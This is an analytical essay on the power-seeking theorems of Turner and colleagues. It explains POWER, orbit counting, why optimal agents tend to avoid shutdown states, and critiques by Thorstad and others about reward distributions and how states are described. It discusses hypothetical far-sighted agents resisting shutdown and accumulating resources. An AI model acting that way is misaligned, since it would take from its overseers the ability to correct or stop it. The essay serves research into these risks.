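# Whether trained objectives resemble the reward distributions assumed in power-seeking theorems

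## What do the power-seeking theorems prove?

The power-seeking theorems prove that, in environments where some actions leave an agent with more options than others, it is optimal for most goals to keep those options open and avoid shutdown. Alexander Turner, a computer scientist then at Oregon State University, began the work in 2019. Turner, Smith and colleagues published the theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), and later papers have extended them.

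The word "most" in the theorems refers to a count of the possible ways to assign rewards to the situations an agent can reach, based on which action they favour. But developers don't pick an AI system's goal at random. They choose data and feedback, a learning algorithm adjusts the system, and the resulting goal may belong to a small and unusual subset of these assignments. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objected that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the system. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, added that an agent acts on the values it has, not on some rearrangement of them. How much this matters depends partly on what the theorems prove, which is both more general and more modest than the title of the 2021 paper suggests.

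### The idea behind the theorems

Informal arguments that AI systems would seek power came before the theorems. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These included protecting themselves and acquiring resources. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of success across many final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

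Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal extends some way into the future can usually do something to further that goal if it is still around then. It therefore has a reason to stay around, even if its designers gave it no concern for its own survival. Bostrom disliked calling this a "drive" because the word suggests an inner urge, and few people feel an urge to file a tax return even though doing so serves many of their goals.

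Thorstad points out that the thesis conflates two claims, that something would help with many goals and that many agents will pursue it. The first does not imply the second. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The theorems rule out this gap by modeling an agent as having a single reward function that covers everything it values, including its scruples, and as doing whatever scores best on that function. Whether an agent would rob the bank then depends on which reward function it has.

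### States, rewards and policies

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. An MDP consists of states, actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives every state a number. The theorems treat this function as the agent's goal, whereas in training it is the signal that shapes the system. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, admit that calling reward a goal is loose, because a trained network need not pursue the reward it was trained on.

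A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, so at γ = 0.5 a reward two steps away counts a quarter as much as an immediate one. An agent with γ close to 1 is far-sighted. An optimal policy maximizes total discounted reward.

The running example in the 2021 paper has eight states. From the start, the agent can enter a left room, enter a right room, or move to a shutdown state. It can't leave either room or the shutdown state once it is there. Each room has an entrance state that leads to two more states, A and B on the left and C and D on the right. In the right room, the agent can stay at C, stay at D, or move between the two. The left room is the same except that the agent can't stay at B and must return to A on the next step.

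To compare the rooms without fixing a goal, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by its visit distribution, a list of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. With γ = 0.9, an agent that goes left and settles at A has discounted visit counts of 1 for the start, 0.9 for the left entrance and 8.1 for A. The policy's value is the sum of each count multiplied by that state's reward. So the agent's options are the visit distributions available to it, and a reward function only determines which is best. An agent that goes left has four options: it can settle at A, visit B first and then settle at A, or alternate between A and B, starting from either. An agent that goes right has the matching four and two more, both of which end with it settled at D.

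Some options are never the single best choice. For instance, alternating between C and D cannot beat staying at whichever has the higher reward. Turner and colleagues call such options dominated and exclude them where the proofs allow it.

### How POWER measures a state

People often use "power" to mean the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they happen to be. Turner and colleagues turn this into a number by averaging over goals. Write V(s, γ) for the most discounted reward an agent can collect from state s under a reward function R. Then

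POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)],

where the average runs over some probability distribution of reward functions. They subtract R(s) because the agent receives the reward of its present state whatever it does next, so that reward reflects no control over the future. The factor in front keeps the figure finite: without it, the total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

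Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and that γ is very close to 1. An agent in the shutdown state gets that state's reward forever, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one draw. In the right room, a far-sighted agent settles at the better of C and D, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. In the left room, it either stays at A or alternates between A and B, and its POWER is 7/12. Going right is the best choice for about 47 percent of reward functions, going left for 29 percent and shutting down for 24 percent.

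The formula for POWER has no term for other people or for control over them. Thorstad notes that an agent with high POWER is well placed to achieve its goal, which might be to benefit humanity or to save the whales.

### Counting over permutations

Unlike the percentages above, the published theorems do not depend on that particular way of drawing rewards. They are based on comparing a reward function with its rearrangements.

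The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that can be made by permuting which state gets which reward. With eight states and eight different rewards, the orbit has 40,320 members. Probability distributions over reward functions have orbits formed in the same way. Turner and colleagues write that one quantity is at least as great as another "for most" reward functions when, in every orbit, the first quantity is strictly greater for at least as many members as it is strictly smaller.

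Proving such a claim requires a symmetry in the environment. One set of options contains a copy of another if swapping certain pairs of states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger. In the example, swapping A with C, B with D, and the left entrance with the right turns every course through the left room into a course through the right room.

If a reward function makes going left strictly better than going right, applying the swap to its rewards makes going right strictly better. The right room now offers everything that made the left room attractive, plus the option of settling at D. The left room now has the right room's old rewards, but gives the agent less freedom to exploit them. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so each reward function that favours left has its own right-favouring partner in the same orbit. Each orbit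 therefore contains at least as many reward functions that favour right as favour left.

Some goals favour going right both before and after the swap. For example, a goal might give a reward of 3 at B, 2 at D, and 0 elsewhere. A far-sighted agent on the left can be at B only every other step, so it averages 1.5 per step. It does better to go right and stay at D, where it gets 2 every step. Swapping the two rewards raises the reward at D to 3, which makes going right better still.

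Two results in the paper generalize this reasoning. Proposition 6.6 shows that if the options at one state contain a copy of the undominated options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions over reward functions, at every discount rate. Proposition 6.9 shows that if the options that follow one action contain a copy of those that follow another, the first action tends to lead to higher POWER and also tends to be optimal.

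Proposition 6.9's claim about POWER holds only if the agent cannot return to the fork after taking the action with fewer options. Its claim about optimality holds only if no third action leads into the regions being compared. In the example, this second condition would fail if the agent could walk back out of the right room, because the region beyond that room would then include the shutdown state, which the agent can also enter directly from the start.

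The behaviour these propositions describe need not be harmful. In one of the paper's examples, a robot crosses a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase would reduce the robot's options, so the result suggests that optimal policies tend not to break it immediately.

The results also compare only two things at a time. Most reward distributions give the right room more POWER than the left room, and most give the left room more than the shutdown state. These need not be the same distributions, so it does not follow that most distributions rank all three in that order.

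### Why shutdown usually loses

Exact copies of this kind are rare in complicated environments, where the route to one region seldom matches the route to another step for step. Theorem 6.13 avoids this problem by setting γ = 1 and considering agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future. For these agents, the route doesn't matter, only the share of time they spend in each state in the long run. If one set of these long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, and the states involved play no part in the remaining outcomes worth choosing, then optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set.

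Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which an agent can remain forever. If the agent could settle elsewhere instead, then for most reward functions, optimal policies do not end up in that state. The agent may still pass through it. For example, a robot that could idle indefinitely in the centre of a room tends not to stay there forever, but it may cross that spot on its way elsewhere. An agent cannot leave a shutdown state, however, so it can avoid ending up there only by never entering. This leads to the paper's best-known conclusion, that average-reward-maximizing agents tend to avoid shutdown.

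The video game Pac-Man gives the simplest case to count. A ghost stands to the player's left, so going left means immediate death. Turner and Tadepalli reduce the game to three final outcomes: death, eating a cherry, and eating an apple. If the agent values one outcome at 10, another at 5 and the third at 0, there are six ways to assign those values.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
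| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Death comes first in two rows and survival in four. Swapping the values of death and the cherry turns each row where death comes first into one where survival does, and swapping death and the apple gives a different such row. The 2021 theorems guaranteed only that survival would come first at least as often as death. Turner and Tadepalli later proved that several distinct swaps imply a correspondingly larger majority, which here is two to one.

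The ratio grows with the number of outcomes. If the player could reach a thousand different endings by staying alive, and no two endings had the same value, death would rank first in one of every 1,001 assignments. This is why the argument can look so strong in large environments, and why it depends so heavily on whether each row of the table should get the same weight.

### When the more powerful choice is a detour

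Optimal agents do not always head for the states with the most POWER. Turner initially took an early version of the work to show roughly that they do, until the researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out the mistake in his interpretation. Writing under his forum name, TurnTrout (2019) corrected it in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* with an example that Shah had suggested. A school leaver can go to college and then choose between two careers, or go to trade school, which leads to a third career and still allows college afterwards. Trade school gives more power because it keeps all three careers available. But if every way of rewarding the careers is equally likely, one of the two college careers is best two times in three, and the optimal plan is then to go straight to college.

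The 2021 paper contains an abstract counterpart, with rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with a POWER of 2/3, which are the averages for the best of three draws and the best of two, as with the careers. But the first action is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, against 2/3 for the second. POWER measures how well agents do on average, while the probability that an action is optimal depends on how often it comes out ahead, so the two can rank actions differently. Turner and colleagues also show that counting over orbits instead of using one distribution does not remove the problem.

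The two measures do agree at a fork where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. The action with more outcomes then tends both to give more POWER and to be optimal for an agent that maximizes average reward. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. Shutdown fits this description well. Many other ways of gaining power, such as earning money before deciding what to spend it on, look more like trade school, and the theorems prove no general result about them.

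### What the authors did not claim

The published proofs cover finite, fully observable environments and exactly optimal policies. Turner and colleagues noted that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expected the main conclusions to carry over. Assuming optimality also makes the definition of power depart from the word's ordinary meaning. An optimal agent in the model would follow the policy of buying the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that a person has the power to win the lottery because such a policy exists.

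The proofs need one set of options to match part of another exactly, and randomness can also break that match. If moves failed slightly more often in the left room than in the right, the match could break even if the rooms were otherwise identical. The paper leaves "almost similar" cases to future work. It also leaves open whether the results about optimal actions at γ = 1 extend to agents that discount the future very slightly.

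The theorems attract public interest because they seem to bear on whether power-seeking agents would disempower people, but the paper only conjectures about this. Turner and colleagues expected that far-sighted optimal agents would generally stop people from switching them off if they could. They also extrapolated that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but said they did not yet understand formally if or when POWER-seeking disempowers anyone else. Thorstad is right that an argument about catastrophe depends mostly on the step from seeking POWER to disempowering others, and that the theorems do not supply it. An agent that avoids a shutdown state in an MDP has kept its options open, but whether it would harm people to do so depends on what else is in the environment and how harm affects its reward.

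"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" states that its results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". It acknowledges that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warns that it may be hard to find one without bad incentives. A footnote adds that "most" gives every member of an orbit the same weight, although in practice people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

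## Do the theorems assume that goals are drawn uniformly at random?

The published theorems don't assume that goals are drawn uniformly at random, though the first versions came close. Turner's 2019 and 2020 results covered only goals whose reward for each state is drawn independently at random. The 2021 paper covers every probability distribution over goals, including one that assigns all the probability to a single goal. To be this general, it counts power-seeking goals instead of making claims about how probable they are. Turning that count into a probability requires a further assumption about where an AI system's goal comes from.

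### Random rewards in the first versions

In the 2019 version, each state's reward was drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. An early draft of the 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues allowed any continuous distribution over that range, as long as each state's reward was drawn independently from the same one. Rewards drawn this way are independent and identically distributed (IID), so no state is more likely than another to have a high reward.

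The distribution represents an observer's beliefs about the agent's goal. Turner and colleagues noted that it can be uniform, which gives it the most entropy and so, roughly, builds in the least information. They also described a setting in which goals are actually drawn at random. An agent periodically receives a new task from a known distribution and has enough free time between tasks to reach any state. It should use that time to move to the state from which it would do best on average.

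Few designed goals look like IID draws. IID draws assign unrelated rewards to nearly identical situations, whereas a designer would usually reward those situations similarly. Turner and colleagues remark that most reward functions for Pac-Man do not resemble the game's original score.

Even for IID rewards, the general result that Turner hoped to prove was false. After the correction about college and trade school, he still saw "a pretty good chance" of proving that, from any given starting point, agents tend to seek out states that give them more control over the future. The theorem he had at the time was partly circular. It divided a state's POWER among the agent's possible courses of action, but it weighted each course by how often that course was optimal, so nobody could use it to find out which courses were likely to be optimal without already knowing.

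By the end of 2020, Turner had found a counterexample and published a second correction. In it, an agent at a crossroads can go up or right. Going up leads to a single state, where the agent stays forever. Going right leads through two states in a row to a fork, where the agent picks one of two final states and stays there. Only the right-hand route includes a choice, so going right gives more POWER under every continuous IID distribution, but going up can be optimal more often.

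Whether going up or going right is better more often depends on the shape of the reward distribution. An agent that goes up gets the same reward at every step, so its average reward is a single draw from the distribution. An agent that goes right gets a mixture of several draws. Suppose the distribution is left-skewed, so that high rewards are common and low ones are rare but can be very low. More than half of all draws then lie above the mean. A mixture tends to fall nearer the mean than a single draw does, so the single draw from going up is higher than the mixture more often than not.

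Turner and colleagues used a distribution in which a draw falls below x with probability x², and set the discount rate γ at 0.12, which makes the agent very short-sighted. Their draft put the probability that going up is optimal at about 91 percent, which is too high. A single draw exceeds a value w with probability 1 − w², and the mixture averages at least 2/3. Since the average of w² is never less than the square of the average of w, the probability cannot exceed 1 − (2/3)², or about 56 percent. Working through the example gives about 51 percent, compared with just under 50 percent when rewards are uniform. The margin is small but enough to refute a claim about every IID distribution.

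The draft also included a proof that, even with IID rewards, the map of an environment does not in general determine which action is more likely to be optimal, because the answer also depends on the shape of the distribution. In the crossroads example, the shape does not matter for an agent that cares only about the distant future. That agent wants the best of three final states, each equally likely to be best, so it goes right two times in three.

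### What "most" means in the published paper

The 2021 paper drops the IID requirement. Its results about which actions are optimal hold for any probability distribution over reward functions, and its results about POWER hold for any bounded distribution. Turner and colleagues point out that this includes distributions that assign probability 1 to a single reward function, so the theorems also apply to individual goals.

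They do this by permuting whole distributions. For example, suppose a bell-shaped distribution over the rewards of two states usually gives the first state more reward. Its orbit has two members, the original and a mirror image that usually gives the second state more.

"Most" still refers to a count within each orbit (Definition 6.5 in the paper). Turner and colleagues compare the count to a vote. Every member of the orbit has one vote, however likely it is to describe a real agent.

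The share of an orbit that favours an option can be far from the probability that the agent takes it. In the environment with two rooms and a shutdown state, suppose the designers are certain to produce an agent that gets a reward of 1 in the shutdown state and 0 everywhere else. The orbit has eight members, one for each state that could hold the reward. Six favour entering a room and one favours shutting down. The last puts the reward at the starting state, which the agent leaves immediately whatever it does, so it favours neither. Most of the orbit therefore favours entering a room, as the theorems predict, even though the probability that this agent shuts down is 1.

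No theorem could show that power-seeking is probable under every distribution, because some distributions put all their probability on goals that favour shutdown. The older results gave a probability for a narrow class of distributions, while the newer ones cover every distribution but give only a count.

In their discussion section, Turner and colleagues infer from the count that, "in the absence of prior information", one should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking where the theorems' conditions hold. This inference relies on the principle of indifference, under which someone with no reason to favour any of several possibilities treats them as equally likely. But designers' efforts to specify good rewards are prior information, as Turner and colleagues grant. Their warning that these efforts may fail is plausible, but it is a claim about designers and does not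 follow from the count.

### From a count to a probability

If every permutation leaves a distribution unchanged, that distribution is the only member of its orbit, so whatever holds for most of the orbit must hold for it. Turner and colleagues prove this in an appendix and give IID distributions as the main example.

The rewards do not have to be independent, though. Suppose one state, picked uniformly at random, gets a reward of 1 and every other state gets 0. These rewards depend on each other, because a reward at one state rules out a reward anywhere else. But permuting the states doesn't change the distribution, so the majority result still carries over. Goals don't have to be equally likely either. A distribution can strongly prefer goals with one large reward to goals with many medium ones, as long as it gives the same probability to every arrangement of the same rewards across states.

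The count becomes a probability if we assume that goals are distributed uniformly within each orbit, which is a much weaker assumption than uniformity over all goals. It is still a strong assumption about a designed system, because it implies that people who try to reward the shutdown state are no more likely to succeed than to reward any other particular state by mistake.

Turner generalized the Pac-Man ratio in a later post, *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*. If the larger set of options contains n separate copies of the smaller set, then an option in the larger set is optimal for at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit. If the distribution treats all arrangements alike, the probability that an option in the larger set is optimal is also at least n/(n + 1).

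Turner also argued that the majority can persist from one decision to the next. Suppose that staying on is strictly better than shutting down under 99.99 percent of the goals in an orbit, because under each of them some other long-run outcome is better than shutdown. Avoiding shutdown is then better under those same goals in every situation where the agent can still reach the better outcome, so the majority does not have to be established again at each decision.

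### When some goals are likelier than others

Designers try to make some arrangements more likely than others, so the important case is when members of an orbit have different probabilities. The pairing argument behind the theorems extends to this case. The bound below is a new calculation and does not come from Turner's papers.

Call the small set of options A and the large set B. Suppose that each goal R that favours A has n different permuted versions that favour B, and that no two goals share a version. Suppose also that each version is at least λ times as probable as the goal it came from. Together, the n versions of R then have a probability of at least nλ × P(R). Adding this up over all the goals that favour A gives

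P(B) ≥ nλ × P(A), and so P(B)/P(A) ≥ nλ,

where P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that the agent's goal favours A and B. If permuting a goal never changes its probability, λ is 1 and the odds are at least n to 1, as in the plain count. If λ is smaller, the guarantee shrinks in proportion.

| Versions per goal (n) | Relative probability (λ) | Minimum share of the count for B | Minimum probability of B |
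|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 99% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 99.9999% | 99.9999% |
| 1,000,000 | one in a billion | 99.9999% | 0.1% |

The table leaves out goals that favour neither set. With n = 100 and λ = 0.01, nλ is 1. Goals that favour B outnumber the others by a hundred to one, but the bound guarantees only that they have at least as much probability. With n = 1,000,000 and λ at one in a billion, nλ is 0.001. Goals that favour B then outnumber the others by a million to one, but the bound guarantees them only at least a thousandth as much probability. The guarantee is weaker in the second case because λ is ten million times smaller, while n is only ten thousand times larger.

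These figures are minimums, and the true probability of B may be much higher, because the least likely version of any goal sets λ even if other versions are far more likely. Suppose that 99 of a goal's 100 versions are a million times less probable than the original, while the last is exactly as probable. The bound then gives only 0.0001, although the last version alone makes B at least as probable as A. B's true probability depends on the combined probability of the versions, so one natural mistake, such as mixing up two similar outcomes, can add more to it than a vast number of bizarre ones.

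The probabilities in the bound can describe how often a training process produces each goal, or how strongly a well-informed observer expects each one, but not the agent's own uncertainty about what it values. As Thorstad points out, an agent in the model already takes that uncertainty into account when it maximizes expected reward, so permuting its beliefs doesn't help explain how it will act. On his reading, the count matters only if designers or training environments could easily have been different enough to give the agent something like a permuted reward, and λ measures how easily that could have happened.

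### How small could λ be?

The objection to counting is strongest when stated in terms of λ. Training is meant to make some goals far more likely than their permuted versions. If it succeeds, λ may be so small that nλ is small even when n is very large.

Suppose the designers who want the agent to value the shutdown state succeed 94 percent of the time, and each of the six states in the two rooms gets the reward by mistake 1 percent of the time. Here n is 6, λ is 1/94, and the agent avoids shutdown 6 percent of the time. If the rooms grow to contain six million states, the vote against shutdown, which was six to one, becomes six million to one. But if the designers still make a mistake only 6 percent of the time, each particular mistake is a million times less likely, and the agent still avoids shutdown 6 percent of the time.

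In this example, λ falls exactly as fast as n rises, because listing more possible mistakes divides the same total chance of error among more of them. Thorstad makes a similar point about people, whose chance of having bad values need not rise with the number of bad things they could do.

Some permuted goals may have no chance of arising. Designers often build a reward out of a few features, such as by adding points for a vehicle's speed and subtracting points for the fuel it burns. In *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, Turner acknowledges that permuting such a reward may produce one that the features cannot express. If the designers can adjust only how much each feature counts, that permuted reward has a probability of zero. Other permuted rewards may be possible but less likely because they take longer to describe.

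Thorstad concludes that a theorem with no assumptions about designers shows, at most, that designers should use some judgement. He accepts that choosing a good reward function might be difficult, but insists that defenders must argue for this rather than assume it. He is right, at least when people use the theorems to predict what a trained system will do. Predicting this from the bound requires a reason to think that λ is not too small, or that at least some permuted versions are likely, and the theorems don't provide one.

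Defenders can first reply that n is extremely large in any rich environment. Turner wrote in the same post that an agent in the real world could do "trillions and trillions" of things if it stayed alive, and not much otherwise. If n is a trillion, even a λ of one in a billion gives odds of at least a thousand to one in favour of staying alive. Nobody knows what λ is for any real training process, so critics cannot assume it is smaller than one in a trillion.

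The size of n helps only if the chance of error grows with n, which could happen if each new outcome brought its own risk that the agent would come to value it. But if a richer environment only divides up a fixed chance of error, as the larger rooms do, the critics can explain a tiny λ without showing that training is nearly perfect. Designers who failed half the time, with their failures spread evenly over a trillion permuted goals, would have a λ of one in a trillion.

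Not knowing λ gives the defenders somewhat more support, though less than the word "most" suggests. Suppose an observer assigns a 10 percent probability to training treating all arrangements alike, and 90 percent to it almost always producing the intended goal. If n is large and the intended goal favours A, the observer should put the probability that the agent's goal favours B at about 10 percent. That could be alarming if B includes resisting shutdown, but the figure comes almost entirely from the observer's initial 10 percent, and raising n from a thousand to a trillion barely changes it.

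Turner did not claim to know which goals training would produce. When a reader of the post asked which possibilities are likely, he replied that he was not trying to say which variants people would "actually be likely to specify". He listed as a remaining problem which methods of specifying rewards leave many more ways to encourage power-seeking than to avoid it. An answer would compare only the number of ways, so it would still need probabilities. It would also need an agreed way to count, because n depends on how finely one divides the world into outcomes.

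## Does the result depend on how outcomes are described?

Yes, the theorems count over a list of states, and dividing the same situation into a different list can reverse the result. In the Pac-Man example, if death, the cherry and the apple are equally likely to be the agent's favourite, death is the favourite one time in three. If we instead describe the cherry and the apple as a single ending, "fruit", and treat death and fruit as equally likely favourites, death is the favourite half the time, although the game has not changed. A distribution that is uniform over one list is not uniform over the other, so choosing a list involves an assumption about which goals are likely.

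### Recounting with ten shutdown states

The environment with two rooms and a shutdown state shows how much the list of outcomes can matter. In the original version, only one of the eight goals that reward a single state favours shutting down. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with ten that are identical except for a serial number, and let the agent choose which to enter. There are then seventeen such goals, and ten favour shutting down.

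Random rewards give a similar reversal. The table shows new calculations for a far-sighted agent whose rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, as in the original example.

| Description of shutdown | Shut down | Go left | Go right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | 24% | 29% | 47% |
| Ten states with separate rewards, agent picks | 76% | 8% | 15% |
| Ten states with separate rewards, chance picks | 11% | 34% | 55% |
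| Ten states that share one reward | 24% | 29% | 47% |

An agent that can choose its own shutdown state gets the highest of ten randomly drawn rewards, which is usually high. If the state is selected at random, the agent can expect only the average of the ten, which is seldom far from 1/2 and seldom higher than the best reward available in the rooms. So extra states make an option more attractive only if the agent can choose among them.

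The last row fits the assumption that the ten shutdown states are indistinguishable, but it excludes nearly all the goals that the theorems count. For example, if a goal gives those ten states the same reward and each of the other seven states a different one, only one in 19,448 members of its orbit gives the ten a common reward. The rest assign different rewards to shutdown states that differ only in serial number.

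### Goals over states and goals over histories

Turner found that the result also depends on whether goals concern states or whole histories. In his example, an agent watches a black-and-white image through a webcam for 50 steps and flips one pixel at each step. If it begins by flipping the first pixel, it "dies", and nothing it does afterwards affects what it sees. The numbers below are for a two-by-two-pixel image, so the agent has four possible moves at each step.

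Suppose the agent's goal is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, and an outcome is the complete sequence of images the agent sees. Dying leads to one sequence, while surviving leaves 4^49 (about 3 × 10^29) possible, because every series of flips produces a different series of images. Swapping the death sequence with each of the others in turn shows that survival is at least as good as dying in all but about one in 3 × 10^29 rearrangements of any such goal.

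The majority is far smaller if the goal is a reward function over states. Turner considered an agent that stays at its final image forever and maximizes its average reward, so only the final image matters. He counted sixteen possible final images for a surviving agent and one for a dead agent. The correct number for a surviving agent is eight, because each flip changes the number of black pixels between odd and even, so the agent can reach only half of the images at the last step.

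Finally, suppose an outcome includes the agent's actions as well as what it sees. A dead agent can still choose which pixel to try to flip, and the history records that choice even though the image doesn't change. Each opening move then leads to the same number of histories. Swapping the histories that follow death with those that follow survival turns every goal that favours one into a goal that favours the other, so exactly as many goals favour death as favour survival. Turner concluded that optimal behaviour for a random goal of this kind would tend to look like "random twitching".

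| What the goal covers | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | Tendency to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final image | 1 | 8 | At least 8 to 1 |
| All images | 1 | About 3 × 10^29 | At least 3 × 10^29 to 1 |
| All images and actions | About 3 × 10^29 | About 3 × 10^29 | None |

Each row of this table allows more goals than the row above it. The tendency to survive grows enormously and then disappears, so we can't justify a list just because it is the most general.

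Turner concluded that convergence comes from caring about what happens in the world, not about which actions one takes. The assumption that a goal concerns only outcomes is reasonable for many goals people would give an AI system, such as curing a disease. But people also want AI systems to follow rules about actions, such as a ban on lying, and the count over images excludes such goals.

### Why any behaviour maximizes something

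The tie in the last row is related to a familiar point about utility theory. Coherence arguments hold that an agent whose choices break certain consistency rules will pass up something it prefers, so a highly capable agent should act as if it maximizes expected utility. Rohin Shah objected that this rules out no behaviour if utility can depend on full histories. For any policy, we can define a utility function that gives the agent 1 each time it follows the policy and 0 each time it doesn't. The policy maximizes that function, so even a robot that twitches forever can be described as maximizing utility.

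This construction needs a small change for tasks that can end early, because the robot might gain by departing from the policy once if that kept the task going and let it collect more 1s later. The function therefore has to assign 0 to every step after the first departure. With that change, every policy is optimal for some utility function, so we can't predict whether an agent will avoid shutdown just from knowing that it maximizes a utility function.

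In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replied that pressure towards coherence can make goal-directed behaviour more likely without ruling out other behaviour. This is plausible for systems trained by grading their results, because they gain nothing by valuing particular sequences of movements. But the prediction then depends on how the systems are trained, which the axioms of utility theory do not describe.

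### Turning an environment into a tree

A forum user called ofer argued that ordinary states can contain the same information as histories. If so, considering only goals over states does not avoid the problem. Turner quotes the objection in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. In ofer's example, a student writes about every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the description of each state includes the blog's contents, two different courses of action can never lead to the same state.

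If each state includes a record of the agent's past actions, the map of the environment becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point. An agent with four possible actions can reach four states in one step, sixteen in two and sixty-four in three, wherever it starts. Under any IID reward distribution, every state has the same POWER, even those in which the agent is dead, as long as something still records the actions it tries to take. Since we could add such a record to any environment, ofer argued that POWER depends on an arbitrary choice unless we choose the reward distribution carefully.

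Turner agreed that convergence disappears for most goals over the enlarged list, but said restricting the reward functions restores it. If we draw IID rewards for the original states and carry them over to the tree, every reward function ignores the blog, so POWER and the optimal actions don't change. The tendency disappears only if each version of the blog gets a separate reward. Turner thought the goals people want to give an agent have enough structure to rule this out. He is probably right about unread blogs, but this is a claim about people's goals, and the mathematics works equally well with either distribution.

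Turner also thought the record was unrealistic, since a security camera cannot film the choices of an agent that no longer exists. In reply, ofer suggested imagining a robot confined to a box, which can't affect the outside world, as if it were dead, but can still affect what is inside. If the laws of physics are deterministic and reversible, a complete description of the present also determines the past, including every movement the robot made. Turner acknowledged that such laws remove convergence for an agent that sees the world's complete state, though not necessarily for one that sees only part of it. So describing states in full physical detail doesn't give a neutral list that supports the theorems.

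A better reason to reject the tree comes from how agents learn. A reinforcement learning lecture at McGill University (2024) describes states as groups of histories that an agent can treat as equivalent. If every point in the tree were completely different from every other, the agent would have nothing to learn. Any system that learns must therefore treat many histories alike, but this does not determine which ones.

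### Does the agent's design determine the list?

Turner once accepted that the theorems depend on subjective choices about how to model an environment, but later changed his mind. In another version of the same essay, *MDPs are not subjective*, he argues that the way an agent receives observations and sends out actions determines its states. In his Pac-Man example, anyone can check that the program doesn't represent death by the red ghost as "5 googolplex" different endings. If it did, and if reward functions could distinguish between them, optimal policies would tend to die immediately.

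In chess programs, for example, the list of outcomes is fixed and the count predicts behaviour well. A traditional program looks several moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches. When programmers replace these scores with random numbers, versions that look further ahead still consistently beat versions that look less far, a result known as the Beal effect. A line of play that leads to more positions is more likely to include a very high number, so the program tends to choose moves that keep many other moves available, which is also good strategy in ordinary chess.

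These programs meet the theorems' assumptions unusually well, because each position gets its own random number. Turner's reply settles which inputs an agent can receive, but it does not establish that trained objectives work in a similar way, because an agent's goal may not depend on most of the differences between those inputs. A black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels can take 2^10,000 forms, but an agent trained to keep a room tidy might care only whether the image shows a tidy room.

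A trained network also need not use its designers' list of states. Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, point out that deep reinforcement learning agents construct their own states. These may never satisfy the Markov assumption, which requires the present state to contain everything from the past that helps to predict the future. If a trained objective depends on these constructed states, we can't determine what to count by inspecting the designers' encoding.

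### Dreamland and the extra atoms

Thorstad uses this dependence on the number of states by replacing the shutdown state with a network of states that he calls Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state represents a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorems imply that most goals favour entering it. With the random rewards used above, a far-sighted agent that can stay in any Dreamland state would enter a ten-state Dreamland 76 percent of the time and a thousand-state one 99.7 percent of the time.

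Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then engineers could remove the threat by telling agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would recognize the dream states as much the same and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this second answer, but it means that the agent would treat a vast network of states much as it treats a single shutdown state. We could then infer little about how likely the agent is to avoid shutdown from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

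Turner's point about encodings does not resolve the dilemma, because engineers could build Dreamland and give each of its states a separate code, whereas adding serial numbers to a shutdown state only changes its description. A defender might accept that most goals on the list favour Dreamland but reply that the goals people worry about do not. For instance, an agent that wanted only to maximize a company's profits would gain nothing by counting sheep. This is a sensible reason to doubt that Dreamland would make AI systems safe. But it also implies that the worrying goals may be unlike most goals on the list, so what most of them favour is weak evidence about what the worrying goals favour.

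A forum commenter made a similar point about two rooms, one of which contains some extra atoms. Ten distinguishable atoms with 100 possible positions each would multiply that room's number of possible states by 10^20, and a sufficiently skilled agent might be able to choose among the arrangements. The number of possible states would then overwhelmingly favour the room with the extra atoms, but nobody would expect a trained agent to prefer it for that reason.

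### Counting only the distinctions that matter

A natural reply is to count two outcomes separately only if the agent's goal could value them differently. This removes the serial numbers, the unread blog, the sheep and the atoms from the count. The count still matters for an agent that cares about many different things, most of which it can get only while it is running.

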